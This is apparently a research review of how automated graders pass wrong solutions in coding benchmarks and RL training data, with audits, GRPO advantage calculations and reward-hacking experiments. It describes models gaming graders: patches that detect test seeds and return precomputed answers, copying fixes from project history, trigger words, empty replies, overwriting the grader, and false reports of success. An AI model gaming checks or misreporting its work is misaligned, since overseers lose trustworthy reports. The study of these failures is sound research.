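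However, an audit can't establish that limit, because a search finds only some of the exposed tasks. DeepSWE's eight additional tasks show how easily a search can miss others. When a search finds nearly all of them, as BenchJack's did, the limit is close to 100% and rules out almost nothing. BenchJack could pass almost every task on SWE-bench Verified, but TestJack refuted only 7.6% of the passes it checked on that benchmark.

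To estimate how much deliberate cheating adds, one also needs the share of runs in which the agent takes an available opening. Call it *u*. Only runs that would otherwise have failed can raise the score, so for an agent whose true success rate on the exposed tasks is *s*, cheating adds about

*E* × (1 − *s*) × *u*.

Suppose that 16% of a benchmark's tasks are exposed, as in the terminal audit, and Gray Swan's rates apply to them. An agent that really solves 45% of both the exposed and the unexposed tasks would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point if it cheated as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra. If it cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, it would gain 5.5 points and score 50.5%, just ahead of an honest agent that solves 50%. The exposed share is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which case applies to a leaderboard. Honest mistakes that happen to pass would raise scores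 further.

Records of a model's runs can show whether a particular score includes solutions the model did not work out itself. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench. Its run records showed that it had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history, which the benchmark had left accessible. The copied patches were correct, so accepting them was not a grading error, but without them the score would have been about 61%.

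## Wrong solutions in the data and environments used for training

Wrong solutions that pass an automated grader distort benchmark scores. They can also enter training in two ways, and the model then learns from them.

In reinforcement learning, each pass earns a reward for the policy (the model in training). The wrong solutions that pass come from the policy's own attempts, so their number and kind can change during training.

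The other route is imitation. A stronger "teacher" model attempts the tasks, and developers train a student model to reproduce the passing runs step by step. The grader only filters the runs, but any wrong solutions it passes are not marked as different from the correct ones the student learns from. The passing runs are a fixed collection, so outsiders can audit them if the developer publishes them.

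### How developers make tasks by the thousand

SWE-bench starts from bugs that people reported. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead creates 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects by putting new bugs into working code.

1. An agent installs the project and runs its tests. A person checks the installation steps and confirms that more than 80% of the tests pass.
2. Language models and simple programs create bugs, for example by rewriting a function, deleting a condition or undoing an old pull request.
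3. A program runs the project's tests on each buggy version and keeps the bug if at least one test now fails.
4. A language model writes an issue about the bug. Its prompt contains the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output.

The project's existing tests serve as the grader, and removing the bug is the reference solution. A bug may break several of a function's behaviours, but it has to fail only one test to be kept. An agent can then pass by restoring only the tested behaviour. The issue also includes code that reproduces the bug, modelled on one of the failing tests, so the agent can often guess what that test checks.

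*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made 8,135 tasks from commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. The researchers looked for tests that fail before the commit and pass after it, and generated tests automatically for commits that had none. A language model then wrote the issue from the change and the failing tests. So for some tasks, no person wrote the issue or the tests.

Hardly anyone reads the tests in collections of this size. Yang and colleagues estimate that SWE-smith took about 20 hours of human labour, or less than 1.5 seconds per task. Most of that time went into installing projects and parsing test logs. By comparison, Rajan reports that engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or about 50 minutes for each of the 480.

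Developers rely instead on an automatic check that the tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference solution. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check runs the tests on only two patches, the reference solution and an empty one. It can't show whether the tests would reject a plausible wrong patch.

Weak tests can affect models long after the original project ends because developers reuse the tasks. For example, *SWE-Master* (2026) describes new runs for training that two other teacher models produced on tasks from SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and two similar collections.

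### Wrong fixes among the runs that passed

Rajan audited the 5,016 passing runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that Yang and colleagues had used to train their student model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Rajan could at first extract patches from 3,973 runs, and 280 of these patches matched the reference solution. From the remaining runs, Rajan took one per task in 12 projects. A language model wrote test inputs and marked those that the issue describes, and a program ran each patch and its reference solution on the test inputs. This gave a usable comparison for 873 runs.

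Rajan repeated the audit on the published R2E-Gym runs, using five projects, and on a sample from Open-SWE-Traces, a collection by NVIDIA.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | Open-SWE-Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing runs compared | 873 | 485 | 384 |
| Behave differently on an input the issue describes | 169 (19.4%) | 81 (16.7%) | not stated |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) | 9 (2.3%) |

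The drop from 19.4% to 6.9% comes from a review by Claude Opus 5.5, which read the issue, both patches and the results. It classed 91 of the 169 differences as harmless, such as a different order or format, and 18 as unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did. A language model had written those issues, and they didn't quite match the fix.

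Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and called another 32 wrong. The share is 6.4% counting only patches that both reviewers called wrong, and 10.5% counting those that at least one did. The two agreed on 79% of the cases, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A separate instance of Opus 5.5 reviewed 40 randomly chosen cases and agreed with the first review on 90% of them.

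No person labelled any of the cases. The reviewers and the teacher were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots. But for 55 of the 60 wrong fixes, Rajan has a new test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails.

The 12 projects were not a random sample either. A later search through the rest of the 5,016 runs, with cheaper test inputs and a stricter review, found 264 more wrong fixes among roughly 4,100 runs (6.4%), which suggests that the choice of projects mattered little.

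One of the wrong fixes looks like an ordinary oversight. It was for a web service that issues access tokens, which let one program act on a user's behalf in another. The patch left out the checks that a request arrives over an encrypted connection and uses a permitted signature method, and the task's tests evidently didn't cover them.

Another patch was fitted to the tests. The code under test draws random numbers, and the tests seed the random number generator with fixed values so that the results are repeatable. The patch inspects the generator to detect those seeds, then returns answers from a table the agent had written in advance.

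### Why Open-SWE-Traces has a lower rate

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig et al., 2026) describes the first version of NVIDIA's collection, which contains 207,489 runs. It includes both passing and failed runs, so users must decide whether to filter out the failures. (The paper gives a pass rate of about 40.6%, but its count of 65,244 passes works out to 31.4%.) The developers removed runs that had changed the tests or looked for the solution in the project's history.

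Rajan sampled 400 passing Python runs from version 2.0, across 229 projects. Seven of the nine wrong fixes were incomplete or broke something else. In the other two tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue.

The 2.3% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.4%. Both the 2.3% and the 6.4% in the later search of SWE-smith come from the stricter review, so the gap between the two collections is probably real. Possible reasons include better teachers, the removal of suspicious runs, and tests that developers wrote for the specific fix, but Rajan's audit can't separate them.

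### From the kept runs to the tests

Each of these percentages is the share of passing attempts that were wrong, so it depends on the teacher as well as the tests. Yang and colleagues report that 6,457 of 17,906 attempts passed. If 6.9% of those passes were wrong and every rejected attempt was also wrong, the tests passed about 446 of 11,895 wrong attempts, a false-positive rate of only 3.7%.

A weaker teacher would produce worse data with the same tests. If 10% of its attempts were correct and the false-positive rate stayed at 3.7%, about 10 correct runs and 3.3 wrong ones would pass out of every 100 attempts, so a quarter of the kept runs would be wrong.

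Developers' choice of which passing runs to keep also affects how many wrong solutions end up in the training data. For *daVinci-Env* (2026), a teacher attempted each task four times, and the developers kept passing runs only from tasks it passed once or twice. This excludes tasks the teacher solves reliably, where wrong passes are probably rarer.

### Audits that find more

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher share of wrong patches in SWE-Gym, a training set built from pull requests in the same way as SWE-bench. Of 1,854 different passing patches from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, it classed 484 (26.1%) as wrong.

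A patch counted as incorrect only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both labelled it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the old code and the reference solution shared. In one case, a patch to the data library pandas passed every test but ignored one of a function's parameters.

Two of the researchers read 15 of the patches without knowing how the audit had classed them. One judged 10 incorrect and the other 12. If those rates hold for all 484, roughly 17% to 21% of the passing patches are wrong. However, the rule misses patches that break nothing but fix only part of the issue, and another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undecided.

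Part of the gap from Rajan's 6.9% is due to the small model. Zhang and colleagues also counted identical patches only once, which probably removes more correct patches than wrong ones. They counted damage to behaviour that already worked, whether or not the issue mentioned it, whereas Rajan did not review the 361 SWE-smith runs that differed from the reference solution only on inputs outside the issue. Some of those runs may well have broken something, so Rajan's figure is better read as a minimum.

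Some of SWE-Gym's tests also reject correct work. Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 tasks and found at least one such test in 1,091 of them.

Liu and colleagues tested whether wrong patches could earn full reward in three other training sets, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. Of 21,099 tasks, 17,861 passed the automatic check. For these tasks, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible wrong patches, such as one that fixes only the reported example, and graded them with the program that computes the reward in training. At least one wrong patch earned full reward on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks (30.0%).

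Scale-SWE accounts for 3,210 of those tasks, or 35.5% of that set. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on a single test from each pull request. The whole count relies on the agent's own judgement that a patch was wrong, and nobody independently reran the patches. But the agent may also have missed some exposed tasks.

The 30.0% doesn't conflict with Rajan's much lower figures, which are shares of passing runs rather than of tasks.

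### What laboratories have disclosed

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) contains the most detailed statement from a laboratory about its own training graders. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, builds tasks from pull requests and applies the same automatic check as the public collections. It acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions, and that passing wrong solutions reinforces incorrect behaviour.

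The team uses a language-model agent to look for faulty tasks. The faults it cites include tests of features unrelated to the instructions, a test that expects a typo in the output, and instructions that refer to a private Slack discussion. The team says filtering out such tasks raises the proportion of good ones, but it doesn't report how often its tests pass wrong patches.

It does report an automated review of training-task runs by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo. The review flagged 30% of the runs for overfitting to visible tests, and 51.6% of the flagged runs passed. Since 60% of all runs passed, flagged runs made up about a quarter of the passes. The review assessed how the model worked rather than whether its patches were correct, so the share of passing runs with incorrect patches could be much lower.

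Anthropic has disclosed a different kind of fault. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Developers try to keep the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, out of grading so that training doesn't reward reasoning for looking good. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. It shows that a fault in grading can go unnoticed during the training of several leading models, though it did not necessarily cause any wrong passes.

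In an appendix to the Alignment Forum version of the post, the author speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The author thinks that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have exposed the error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 random inputs contain no affected one is about 1 in 4,000. Wrong passes are harder to catch this way because the reader has to recognise that a patch is wrong. At the 2.3% rate found in Open-SWE-Traces, 100 random passes would contain at least one wrong patch about 90% of the time.

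No laboratory appears to have published a false-positive rate for the environments used to train its leading models. Outsiders also don't know how many of the tests any person has read, or how much of the training uses tests rather than language-model judges. The public audits are weak evidence about these environments. A laboratory has more money for checking than the SWE-smith project had, but it also trains stronger policies by reinforcement learning, and those may find gaps in the graders that a teacher model's ordinary attempts would never reach.

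## What false positives do during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, how much a wrong pass changes the policy depends on the other runs of the same task. GRPO was used to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that popularised training on automatically checked rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on such rewards is now the basis of most open reasoning models.

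### From verdicts to updates

GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The policy attempts the same task several times, often eight. These runs form a group.
2. The grader gives each run a reward *r* of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the run's advantage:

   *A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

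4. It adjusts the policy so that runs with a positive advantage become more likely and runs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If a share *q* of the group passes, each passing run gets an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*) and each failing run gets −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)). The table lists these values for groups of eight.

| Correct runs (all pass) | Wrong runs that pass | Advantage of each passing run | Advantage of each failing run |
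|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | – |

When two of eight runs are correct and the grader wrongly passes a third, training reinforces all three equally, and the correct runs get less credit than they would have otherwise. When no run is correct, a single wrongly passed run gets an advantage of +2.65 and is the only one reinforced. Had the grader failed that run too, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the task. On an easy task where the other seven runs are correct, the only effect of a wrong pass is that the incorrect run isn't penalized.

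The exact values depend on the implementation. Some programs use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives the lone wrong pass +2.47. The Dr. GRPO variant does not divide by the standard deviation, so the same pass gets +0.88. In every version, a pass gets a larger value when passes are rare, so wrong passes have the most effect on hard tasks.

On harder tasks, false positives are also more often the only passes in a group. The grader in the invented example has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%. Among groups with at least one pass, the share in which every pass is false is only about 1% on tasks the policy actually solves 40% of the time, but 32% on tasks it solves 10% of the time.

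### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the grader errs at random, with a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b* that depend on nothing except whether the run is correct. A correct run then earns an average reward of 1 − *b*, and a wrong one earns *a*. Subtracting the group's mean removes whatever the two have in common and leaves the difference:

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*.

Statisticians call this Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong runs equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong runs more often than correct ones. The grader in the example has a *J* of 0.85.

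Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Let *p* be the probability that the policy produces a wrong solution, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. In a simplified model with large groups, the average advantage of correct runs exceeds that of wrong runs by *J*/σ, and *p* changes over time as

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

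Every factor except *J* is positive while the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of change. If *J* is positive, wrong solutions disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong solutions replace correct ones. On this account, a positive *J* below 1 affects how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The equation also implies that a policy learns slowly from tasks it almost always or almost never solves.

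To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the grader's verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
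| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction at zero, as predicted. The runs stopped before accuracy levelled off, so it is unclear whether noisy training would eventually catch up with clean training.

The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 show that false positives cost more than false negatives. With false negatives alone the model gained 3.2 points, and with false positives alone it gained 1.8. The formula suggests a reason, since dividing by σ makes a pass count for more when passes are rare. A grader that rejects 70% of correct runs and no others produces few passes, but all of them are right. One that accepts 70% of wrong runs passes about three quarters of everything at the start, and most of those passes are wrong. For groups of eight and a success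 rate of 12.8% on every problem, a correct run's average lead over a wrong one comes to about 0.75 in the former case and 0.60 in the latter. (Rad and colleagues connect the result to how quickly errors disappear late in training, but that part of their analysis favours a grader without false negatives, which is the opposite of what they measured.)

Most other experiments with random errors agree. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though *J* was still 0.4.

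### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real graders rarely err at random. A test suite that accepts a particular wrong program will accept it every time, so the false-positive rate can rise as the policy produces more such programs.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied how grader errors affect training, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer. They added known faults to a correct grader and trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random grading errors slowed the improvement but had little effect on final accuracy.

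Faults that the policy could trigger did more damage. One version of the grader also accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on almost every run passed, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy stopped improving.

Another version of the grader accepted any reply that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to open its replies with it and then usually worked out the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

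A low initial error rate does not prevent this. If 5% of wrong replies contain the word at first, the false-positive rate is 5% and *J* is 0.95, which would allow almost normal learning if the errors were random. But replies with the word always pass, and on hard questions they get large advantages, so the word spreads. Once every reply contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and *J* is zero.

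What happens to accuracy along the way depends on what else the policy does when it uses the word. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage. They take all outputs that contain the trigger, compute the advantage that a correct grader would have given each one, and average the results. They then trained with many different three-word phrases as triggers:

- If the phrase was common at the start and its conditional advantage was negative, accuracy collapsed.
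- If the conditional advantage was positive, accuracy levelled off below its normal value.
- If the phrase was rare and its conditional advantage was negative, it usually faded away and did no harm.

A trigger that worked only half the time went unexploited, which Gupta and Joshi attribute to a conditional advantage that was too low.

The grader that accepted near misses is further evidence that the error rate alone doesn't predict the damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the correct value. The grader accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies were less accurate, probably because training pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

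Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. The smaller model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. Training moves a policy away from answers that are wrongly rejected and towards answers that are wrongly accepted, because both changes increase reward.

Using a correct grader on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the policies that had levelled off. Preventing a collapse required using it on one step in two, and the policies generally kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

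### When the flaw is the grader's own

Egashira and colleagues introduced their faults deliberately, but language-model judges already have similar ones, such as accepting near-empty replies. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used such a judge to provide the reward for mathematics problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into producing empty replies. In one run that the paper describes in detail, 200 of the 216 false positives were empty replies, all of them from step 169 onwards.

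Half of the runs did not collapse, so a flaw in the judge is not enough to cause collapse. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for what else is needed. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless reply and how often the judge accepted each kind. They call the product of these two rates the exposure. Multiplying the exposure by the number of replies per training step gives the expected number of rewarded replies of that kind in each step.

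Only 19 of 174,760 replies sampled from their policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, belonged to any of the 14 kinds of worthless reply, and in runs without further preparation the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the worthless replies first, by mixing them into a short round of imitation training. After this, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

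A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit it during training. One judge classified 97.9% of answers correctly and another 93.3%, yet the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in a single run. The more accurate judge accepted certain worthless replies far more often.

Difficulty mattered as much as the worked example suggests. Lyu and colleagues trained on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited the judges only on the hard problems. The judges accepted worthless replies about equally often in both sets, but an accepted worthless reply received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty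 may not explain all of the difference.

In the main runs, worthless replies made up about a quarter of the imitation examples. In six further runs the share was only 3% to 3.8%, and exposure again predicted which kind the policy would exploit first. Shares this small could arise by accident when developers collect passing runs from a teacher model. In *Countdown-Code*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, 1.2% of the imitation data contained exploits. Two of the six models trained on these data began exploiting the grader within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of the eight models trained without such data also learned to exploit the grader, but their performance stopped improving rather than collapsing.

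### Weak tests that did little measurable harm

The most careful experiment with ordinary unit tests, however, did not find that lasting false positives ruined the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained two copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 250 short Python exercises for 400 steps. One copy's reward depended on the original tests in MBPP, about three per exercise, and the other's depended on the roughly 105 extra tests per exercise in MBPP+. Zhang repeated the experiment with five random seeds and fixed the main analysis in advance.

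Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On 292 other exercises, however, the version of the model trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the version trained on the original tests, and with 95% confidence its lead was no more than 0.75 points.

About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra tests, and that share did not grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and found that 47.6% contained real bugs. In most of the rest, the extra tests were at fault, for example because they used inputs that the exercise ruled out. So roughly 7% of the rewarded programs were wrong, close to the 6.9% that Rajan found in the training data from SWE-smith.

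Two other small models gave similar results, with real bugs in 45% and 63% of the false positives. Zhang later trained both for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which every pass was a false positive still didn't rise. A moderate increase would probably have shown up in the data for one model, but could easily have been missed for the other.

The policy had many chances to learn from false positives. In 12% to 14% of the groups with a passing run, every passing run was a false positive, as in the third row of the table above. But Zhang suggests that training only selected for mistakes the models were already making. Untrained copies produced the same wrong results on most of the exercises that accounted for many false positives. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, the 55 buggy programs were all different, and a search for signs of deliberate exploits found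 none.

This is good evidence that training can still work with a modest number of wrong passes. It is weaker evidence that wrong passes do no harm, for two reasons. First, both versions of the model improved only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by less than 2 points on another benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement. Second, the extra tests also reject a good deal of acceptable code, so the experiment compares a grader that is too lenient with one that is sometimes too strict, and their harms may partly cancel out.

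### Training software agents

All of these experiments used short problems with a single reply. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi write that there were no training studies of how graders' errors affect agents. In a paper from the same month, Liu and colleagues partly fill this gap by training software agents on tasks from the three training sets they had audited for weak tests.

The first experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with their original issues and tests. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0% and stayed near 60% for at least another hundred updates. The weak tests evidently didn't prevent the agent from learning or cause its performance to collapse.

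Better data led to a somewhat higher score. Liu and colleagues selected 7,500 tasks from all three sets, leaving out those whose tests were too loose and rewriting some of the issues. After training on the final data, the same model scored 65.0% on Verified and 38.3% on the original version of SWE-bench Pro. The second score was the same as after training on the unfiltered R2E-Gym tasks. This comparison can't isolate the effect of false positives, because the two collections contain different tasks and the selection also removed other faults.

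Liu and colleagues also compared training runs that differed only in their data. They report that both selecting tasks and strengthening weak tests improved results on new tasks. Stronger tests lowered the success rate on the training tasks, as expected if some of the earlier successes had been wrong passes. This agrees with Zhang that weak tests inflate the reward, but suggests that strengthening them helps agents more than it helped Zhang's small models.

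Two features of the setup may have limited the damage from weak tests. Liu and colleagues did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, which reduces the weight of a lone wrong pass. They also dropped tasks that the policy repeatedly failed, which are the tasks where lone wrong passes are most likely.

The benchmark scores also have a weakness, because SWE-bench takes its tests from pull requests, much as the training sets do. An agent that learned to fix only what such tests usually check could raise both its reward and its benchmark score. Nobody appears to have audited the patches from before and after training, so it is unknown how much of the 14.6-point improvement comes from correct patches.

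Liu and colleagues saw one rewarded fault become more common during training. When the agent wrote a malformed command, the surrounding software returned a hint and let it continue. If the final patch passed, the whole run earned the reward, including any malformed commands. In a stress test on 160 tasks, the success rate climbed to about 70% and then collapsed.

They changed the grader to give no reward to runs with invalid commands. The success rate reached 74.5% before it collapsed again, because the program that read the commands was silently repairing some of the malformed ones. Once the grader checked the model's raw output, the collapses stopped. The patches in the rewarded runs may well have been correct, so the error was a false positive only in the sense that the designers also wanted valid commands and the grader didn't check for them.

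### Why the results differ

Unlike most errors in Zhang's experiment, the harmful errors in these studies reward a single habit on many different tasks. An empty reply can satisfy a faulty judge whatever the question is, and an agent can write malformed commands in any project. Each wrong pass on one task therefore makes wrong passes more likely on the others. A bug that passes the three tests of one Python exercise is usually of no use on another exercise, so reinforcing it may preserve the bug but doesn't teach the policy a habit it can use elsewhere.

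If this explanation is right, some gaps in an agent's training environment are much more dangerous than others. A missing test in one project resembles the gaps in MBPP and will mainly inflate the reward. A fault in the software that runs every project's tests is more dangerous, because it resembles a judge that accepts empty replies. BenchJack found faults of this kind in most of the benchmarks it attacked. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. One small model ended up overwriting the grader in 99.9% of its runs, while actually solving 1.2% of the problems.

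The distinction is less clear for more capable models. Missing tests differ from project to project, but a habit of handling only the example in the issue could be rewarded in many of them. So could a habit of finding the values a test expects and returning them directly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to find such strategies or apply them to new tasks. Zhang makes claims only about models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short exercises.

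Longer and harder tasks would probably increase the risk, since correct runs are rarer there and each wrong pass has more influence on training. Lyu and colleagues cite *CATCH*, a study of programming tasks with planted loopholes, which found that exploitation depends on how often a model attempts it at the start and how hard it is to earn the reward honestly. Both can change during training, so a grader may stop being safe as the policy changes.

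The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. The laboratories' leading models are probably much larger, train for longer and work on tasks that take hours. An experiment that matched those conditions would train one strong agent on weak tests and another on repaired tests for the same tasks, then have people check a sample of both agents' work on new projects. Liu and colleagues' matched comparisons come closest so far, but their final scores came from automated tests.

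## When a false positive rewards an agent for claiming success

An agent's run usually ends with a report, a message telling the user what it did. When training gives one reward to the whole run, the report shares that reward, so a wrong pass can reinforce a false report along with the faulty work:

1. The agent finishes work that doesn't meet the requirement.
2. It reports that the task is complete.
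3. The grader passes the work.
4. The training algorithm makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, including the report.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session that contains the first two steps. A user's program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and reported that they would now exist in time. After a restart, the same errors came back. The routine had discarded every block of database commands because each one began with a comment. A test that checked only whether the program called the routine would have passed this work, and training on that test would have rewarded the false report along with the code.

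### What attempting and stopping earn

Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and the grader has a false-positive rate *a* and never rejects correct work. An agent that always attempts the task and claims success earns, on average,

*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

The second term is the reward for failed work. An agent that stops and reports failure earns 0. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.25, close to the rates that TestJack's counts imply for the tests in five programming benchmarks.

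| Chance that an attempt is right | Average reward for attempting and claiming success | Part earned by failed work | Share earned by failed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.265 | 0.245 | 92% |

Failed work earns more than half of the reward whenever *p* is below *a*/(1 + *a*), which is 0.2 here.

Even with a perfect grader, attempting earns more on average than stopping, as long as *p* is above zero. At *p* = 0.02, false positives raise the average reward an agent gives up by stopping from 0.02 to 0.265. On an impossible task, false positives create the whole incentive, because a perfect grader gives neither agent any reward, while this one gives an average of 0.25 to the agent that claims success.

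A developer can reward admissions of failure, but false positives weaken that remedy. If an admission earns *b*, admitting failure is the better choice only when

*p* < (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

With a perfect grader and *b* = 0.3, an agent does better by stopping when its chance of success is below 30%. With a false-positive rate of *a* = 0.25, that threshold falls to about 7%. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the agent never does better by stopping.

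### When the grader doesn't read the report

This calculation compares attempting with stopping, not a false report with an honest one about the same work. Unit tests can't distinguish those reports. If an agent submits a faulty patch that passes and reports that one case still fails, it gets the same reward as an agent that calls the same patch complete.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive how strongly GRPO, the training algorithm of the previous section, pushes a model towards one of two answers. Their formula also fits the choice between two reports. If *h* is the probability that the agent admits failure after failed work, the average push towards admitting it is proportional to

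*h*(1 − *h*) × (reward for admitting − reward for claiming success).

If the grader ignores the report, the two rewards are equal and the push is zero.

Successful runs can still push the model towards false reports, because they normally end with a report of success and the model may carry that habit over to failed runs. Suppose the agent with *p* = 0.2 admits half of its failures. It then claims success in 60% of its runs. Half of those runs pass, compared with 25% of the runs in which it admits failure, so a run that claims success is twice as likely to be rewarded.

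But a perfect grader would produce a wider gap, passing 33% of the runs with a success report and none of the runs with an admission. A model that merely associates success reports with reward would learn to do so from correct grading too, and random false positives would weaken the association.

False positives strengthen an agent's tendency to claim success only if the agent reports success more often in those runs than in other failed runs. It probably does, because work that passes by mistake tends to look finished, and an agent that has tried its code on the obvious cases is more likely both to pass weak tests and to believe it is done.

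Under either kind of grader, an agent that gives up early loses reward because it leaves no work for the tests to pass. It loses nothing by reporting honestly after it finishes the attempt, but it loses the full *p* + (1 − *p*)*a* if it reports honestly instead of making the attempt. The exception is a state check that passes an agent for doing nothing. When τ-bench forbids a refund, an agent that stays silent or falsely promises one earns as much as an agent that honestly refuses, so training can reinforce silence or false promises.

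### When the grader rewards the claim itself

A language-model judge usually reads the agent's messages, so its false-positive rate can depend on what the agent says. The agent's incentive to report falsely is then the difference between the false-positive rate when it fails but claims success and the rate when it fails and admits it.

Such a difference probably exists, because the judges in Advani's tests usually scored a failed run that admitted failure lower than one that claimed success.

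Models in training have learned to exploit judges like this. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict the output of an agent's tools and a judge scored its predictions. The model began to insert assurances of success into the predicted output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. In a case from Gupta and Joshi's survey, 94% of a policy's replies became just the opening "Thought Process:", with no reasoning after it. However, Yang and colleagues also cite a test in which fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

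Bottman and Oblomkov ran the most controlled experiment on false claims. In one version, a model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct. Half of the functions contain a planted bug. To call a function buggy, the model has to supply an input that makes it fail. A program checks the input, and the model earns *r* if the input is valid and nothing if it isn't. The answer "correct" always earns *b* because the reward program doesn't check it, so the model is rewarded for a false claim whenever it calls a buggy function correct.

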